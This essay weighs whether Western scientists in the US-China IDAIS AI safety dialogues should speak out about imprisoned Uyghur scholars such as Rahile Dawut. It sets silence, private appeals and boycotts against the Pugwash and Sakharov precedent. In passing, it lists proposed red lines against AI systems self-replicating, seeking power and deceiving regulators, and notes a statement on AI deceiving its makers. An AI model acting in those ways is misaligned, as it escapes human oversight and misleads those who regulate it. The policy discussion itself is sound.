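The talks were still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The governments do not appear to have held a session of the dialogue by then, and Bessent did not list human rights among its aims.

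### What the scientists' statements leave out

The IDAIS statements from Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London do not mention human rights, surveillance of citizens or detained scholars. The organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement, which dealt with AI systems that deceive their makers, does not mention them either.

The signatories proposed five red lines in Beijing. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its regulators about any of these. All five concern dangerous systems, so a government that uses AI to watch its critics crosses none of them, though the signatories called the list "non-exhaustive" and promised to add to it.

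The signatories came closest to addressing human rights in London, where they asked developers of AI with advanced hacking abilities to check users' identities and monitor misuse, "with appropriate safeguards for user privacy throughout". They also welcomed cooperation with police and Interpol to identify malicious actors. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains both the English and Chinese texts.

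The London signatories were worried about "non-state actors", a term the English and Chinese versions define differently. The English version covers individuals, criminal groups and others who intend to misuse AI and can. The official Chinese translation defines them as actors without government authorisation and lists ideology among their possible motives. The difference may be accidental, but it could matter to Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, because the Chinese authorities often treat their peaceful advocacy as separatism. In 2021 Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur computer engineer, on an Interpol notice that China had requested and Interpol then cancelled.

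Chinese objections do not fully explain why the statements omit human rights. On 1 November 2023, the day after the date on the first IDAIS statement, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which lists "the protection of human rights" among the matters that governments need to address. The scientists had therefore been more reticent than Beijing required, at least about general references to human rights.

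At another forum, a 2025 meeting in Athens on unacceptable AI risks, participants did suggest "human rights & justice" as one of seven areas for red lines, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). The list records ideas that had notable support, not necessarily unanimous agreement.

### The case for keeping to catastrophic risk

IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), asked governments to "carve out" AI safety as a field where their researchers could work together despite the wider competition between them. Its signatories included Mary Robinson, a former United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights. She may not have approved of every omission, but her signature makes it hard to dismiss the approach as indifference to rights.

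The carve-out is meant to restrain both governments. Washington limits China's access to advanced chips, and many American officials would be glad to restrict scientific contact too. If Western participants raised the issue of prisoners, their Chinese counterparts could raise chip controls, and both sides might spend the meeting on disputes they could not settle.

The London signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. A protest that delayed a warning system by a few months could therefore do serious harm, even if the talks resumed.

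Chinese leaders have also only recently begun to discuss some of these dangers. In July 2026 Xi made his first known public reference to the risk of losing control of AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, which adds that it is still unclear whether he shares Western researchers' concerns. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that current relations allowed (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Scientists who have waited years for this opening have good reason to protect it.

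Still, when the Venice signatories asked governments to separate safety research from competition over AI capabilities, they did not ask scientists to stop talking about colleagues in prison. A participant can fully support that separation, attend every session and also sign a letter about a prisoner.

### The case against silence

In his 2002 essay "The Anaconda in the Chandelier", the sinologist Perry Link compared Chinese censorship to a snake coiled above a dinner table. It rarely moves and never explains what is forbidden, so the people below decide for themselves what is safe to say and usually stay silent about more than they need to. Link was writing about writers and scholars, but his argument applies to any dialogue whose participants have never found out which remark would end it. The contrast between the first IDAIS statement and the Bletchley Declaration is a possible example.

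Yves Moreau, a Belgian bioinformatician, objects to scientists' complicity. In *Nature* in December 2019, he called on researchers, publishers and companies to act against the use of DNA profiling to monitor Uyghurs and other minorities. He also challenged individual papers, and in 2024 a genetics journal retracted 18 papers from China after he raised concerns about consent. Moreau did not write about AI safety talks, but his objection would apply if a Chinese institute used its participation alongside famous Western scientists to make its surveillance work look respectable.

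Critics can also use Gardels's argument for IDAIS. He thought that only "the ethical weight of a group of disinterested scientists" could counter the companies and governments racing to build AI. If the scientists' influence depends on their ethical weight, staying silent about an obvious injustice could weaken that influence.

The safety proposals depend on some freedoms. The signatories in Venice wanted incident reports, independent audits and a personal duty for engineers to protect the public. An engineer can hardly do that if the police punish people who report bad news. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new respiratory disease, later identified as Covid-19. Sakharov argued that closed societies were hard to trust on disarmament, and an AI accident that officials want to hide raises the same difficulty. Protection for people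 who report accidents is a human right that a safety dialogue could discuss without leaving its subject.

Official talks have already included criticism. When American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the American side raised concerns about China's misuse of the technology, the White House said. The Biden administration never held a second round. But that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the criticism had not prevented an agreement.

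### How China differs from the Soviet Union

AI can help police track people, whereas nuclear weapons played no part in the KGB's surveillance of Sakharov in Gorky. In 2019 Human Rights Watch analysed a phone app connected to a mass surveillance system in Xinjiang, which flagged people for investigation over matters such as unusually high electricity use. AI's role in policing weakens the claim that human rights fall outside the subject of the dialogues. Participants may still choose to concentrate on catastrophes, but they would need to justify that choice by urgency or usefulness. They would also have to examine surveillance by Western governments and companies.

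Chinese participants may be in more danger from foreign criticism than Soviet officials were. In 2014 a court in Xinjiang gave the Uyghur economist Ilham Tohti a life sentence for separatism, and state media accused him of working with foreigners to draw international attention to the region. Many IDAIS participants from China are working scientists with laboratories and students to protect. Western colleagues should not ask them to sign a protest or pass on a complaint, and those who do protest should say clearly that the Chinese participants had no part in it.

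Scientific ties are also much closer. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). In AI safety, China has been the United States' largest foreign partner since 2017, though most American papers have no foreign co-author. Because the two sides have so many other contacts, losing one meeting would isolate them less than in 1980. But a general boycott would disrupt far more careers, including those of many Chinese students abroad, and be much harder to organise.

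China also probably needs the exchange less than the Soviet Union did. McGuire thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe that it can catch up. It already faces American limits on chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that on 16 November the US Commerce Department added restrictions on remote access to some of them. Beijing might barely notice a scientists' boycott among these measures, or assume that Washington had arranged it.

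China's record of retaliation gives cautious participants a stronger argument for silence than Pugwash had. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the 2010 Peace Prize to the jailed writer Liu Xiaobo, China froze political relations with Norway for six years, although the committee is independent of the government. In March 2021, in response to Western government sanctions over Xinjiang, China sanctioned the British Uyghur specialist Jo Smith Finley and MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. The episode shows that researchers can lose access in a quarrel between governments, but it is a poor guide to how China would treat a scientist who signed a letter.

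Holding both countries to the same standard is another difficulty, because the United States has prosecuted scientists too. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage under which prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese funding or jobs. They dropped the case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. The department ended the programme after complaints that it encouraged suspicion of people with Chinese backgrounds.

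Chinese participants could fairly ask Western colleagues who criticise Beijing whether they had also defended Chen and Hu. The cases are very different, since American courts and prosecutors eventually corrected the two American cases and Chen returned to his laboratory, while Tohti is serving a life sentence. A fair account would cover both countries and describe that difference. A joint statement is unlikely to do so, because Chinese participants cannot safely criticise Beijing, though every participant can safely criticise Washington. Individuals can avoid this problem by writing separate letters.

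### Five responses to Rahile Dawut's imprisonment

Rahile Dawut, a Uyghur anthropologist at Xinjiang University, studied her people's folklore and shrines. She disappeared in December 2017 while preparing to travel to Beijing. In September 2023 the Dui Hua Foundation, an American group that asks Chinese officials about prisoners, reported that she was serving a life sentence for endangering state security. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said she had no information about the case.

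Dawut does not work on AI, and there is no public evidence that AI played a part in her arrest. Her case is therefore further from IDAIS's subject than Sakharov's was from Pugwash's.

| Response | Likely gain | Likely cost | Historical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | No added risk to the talks or to Chinese participants | No help for Dawut; participants look less independent | Weak that the talks need it |
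| Private appeal | News of her health, perhaps contact with her family | Low, but officials can ignore it and outsiders cannot check it | Thin for Pugwash; somewhat better in China |
| Statement of principle | Wording that people can quote in later cases | Difficult drafting; Beijing can sign it and change nothing | Good that Beijing would accept it; poor that it frees anyone |
| Naming her publicly | Pressure on Beijing and support for her family | Lost visas or meetings; suspicion of Chinese colleagues | Mixed in the Soviet case; discouraging in China |
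| Conditional attendance | Leverage, if the hosts value the meeting | Lost discussion of urgent risks | Weak for scientists acting alone |

Reticence like Pugwash's over Sakharov is justified only if speaking out would endanger the talks. The Soviet evidence mostly suggests that it wouldn't, since two American bodies protested and still got their arms talks. China's treatment of Norway and MERICS makes that precedent less reassuring, and nobody has yet tested how Beijing would treat an AI dialogue whose participants spoke out.

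IDAIS participants met senior officials after both meetings in China, which gave them good opportunities for a private appeal. Approaching one of those officials would be safer than asking a Chinese scientist to carry the message. Participants could begin by asking for proof that Dawut is well and for her to be allowed contact with her daughter in the United States. A government can grant such requests without admitting that it was wrong to jail her. Dui Hua has worked this way for decades, and Chinese officials have answered many of its enquiries, sometimes with news of a shorter sentence, though it is hard to prove that the enquiry was the cause. Participants could also keep a dated record of each appeal, which Pugwash's defenders lack, and publish it later.

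A statement of principle would be easiest to agree on if it dealt with AI safety work. Participants could declare that researchers must be free to travel, publish and report accidents without punishment. Beijing signed broader language at Bletchley, and the Soviet delegates accepted a human rights clause at Hamburg in 1980. That clause freed nobody, and a similar one would probably do nothing for Dawut unless somebody later quoted it on her behalf.

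Supporters have already named Dawut publicly, and the network Scholars at Risk gave her an award in 2020, but she is still in prison as far as anyone outside China knows. The European Parliament's 2019 Sakharov Prize did not free Tohti either. Dawut may never hear of such support, whereas Sakharov could sometimes pick up foreign radio in Gorky. But publicity keeps officials from assuming that everyone has forgotten her, and it lets her daughter know that colleagues care. A letter that Western participants signed in their own names, separate from any IDAIS statement, would carry the least risk for their Chinese colleagues.

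Refusing to attend would put some pressure on Chinese hosts. Yao has said that Shanghai could attract foreign experts and become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance (Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). Western scientists could decline to meet in China and offer Singapore or London instead, which would withhold prestige while keeping the talks going. This protest would be reasonable but very unlikely to win Dawut's release, because her sentence is part of Beijing's wider policy in Xinjiang. Thousands of scientists boycotted the Soviet Union over Orlov, and he still served his full camp term.

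Orlov left the Soviet Union after an American president asked for his release before a summit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Scientists who advise the American government on AI could ask it to raise Dawut's case there, without making any AI agreement depend on China's answer.
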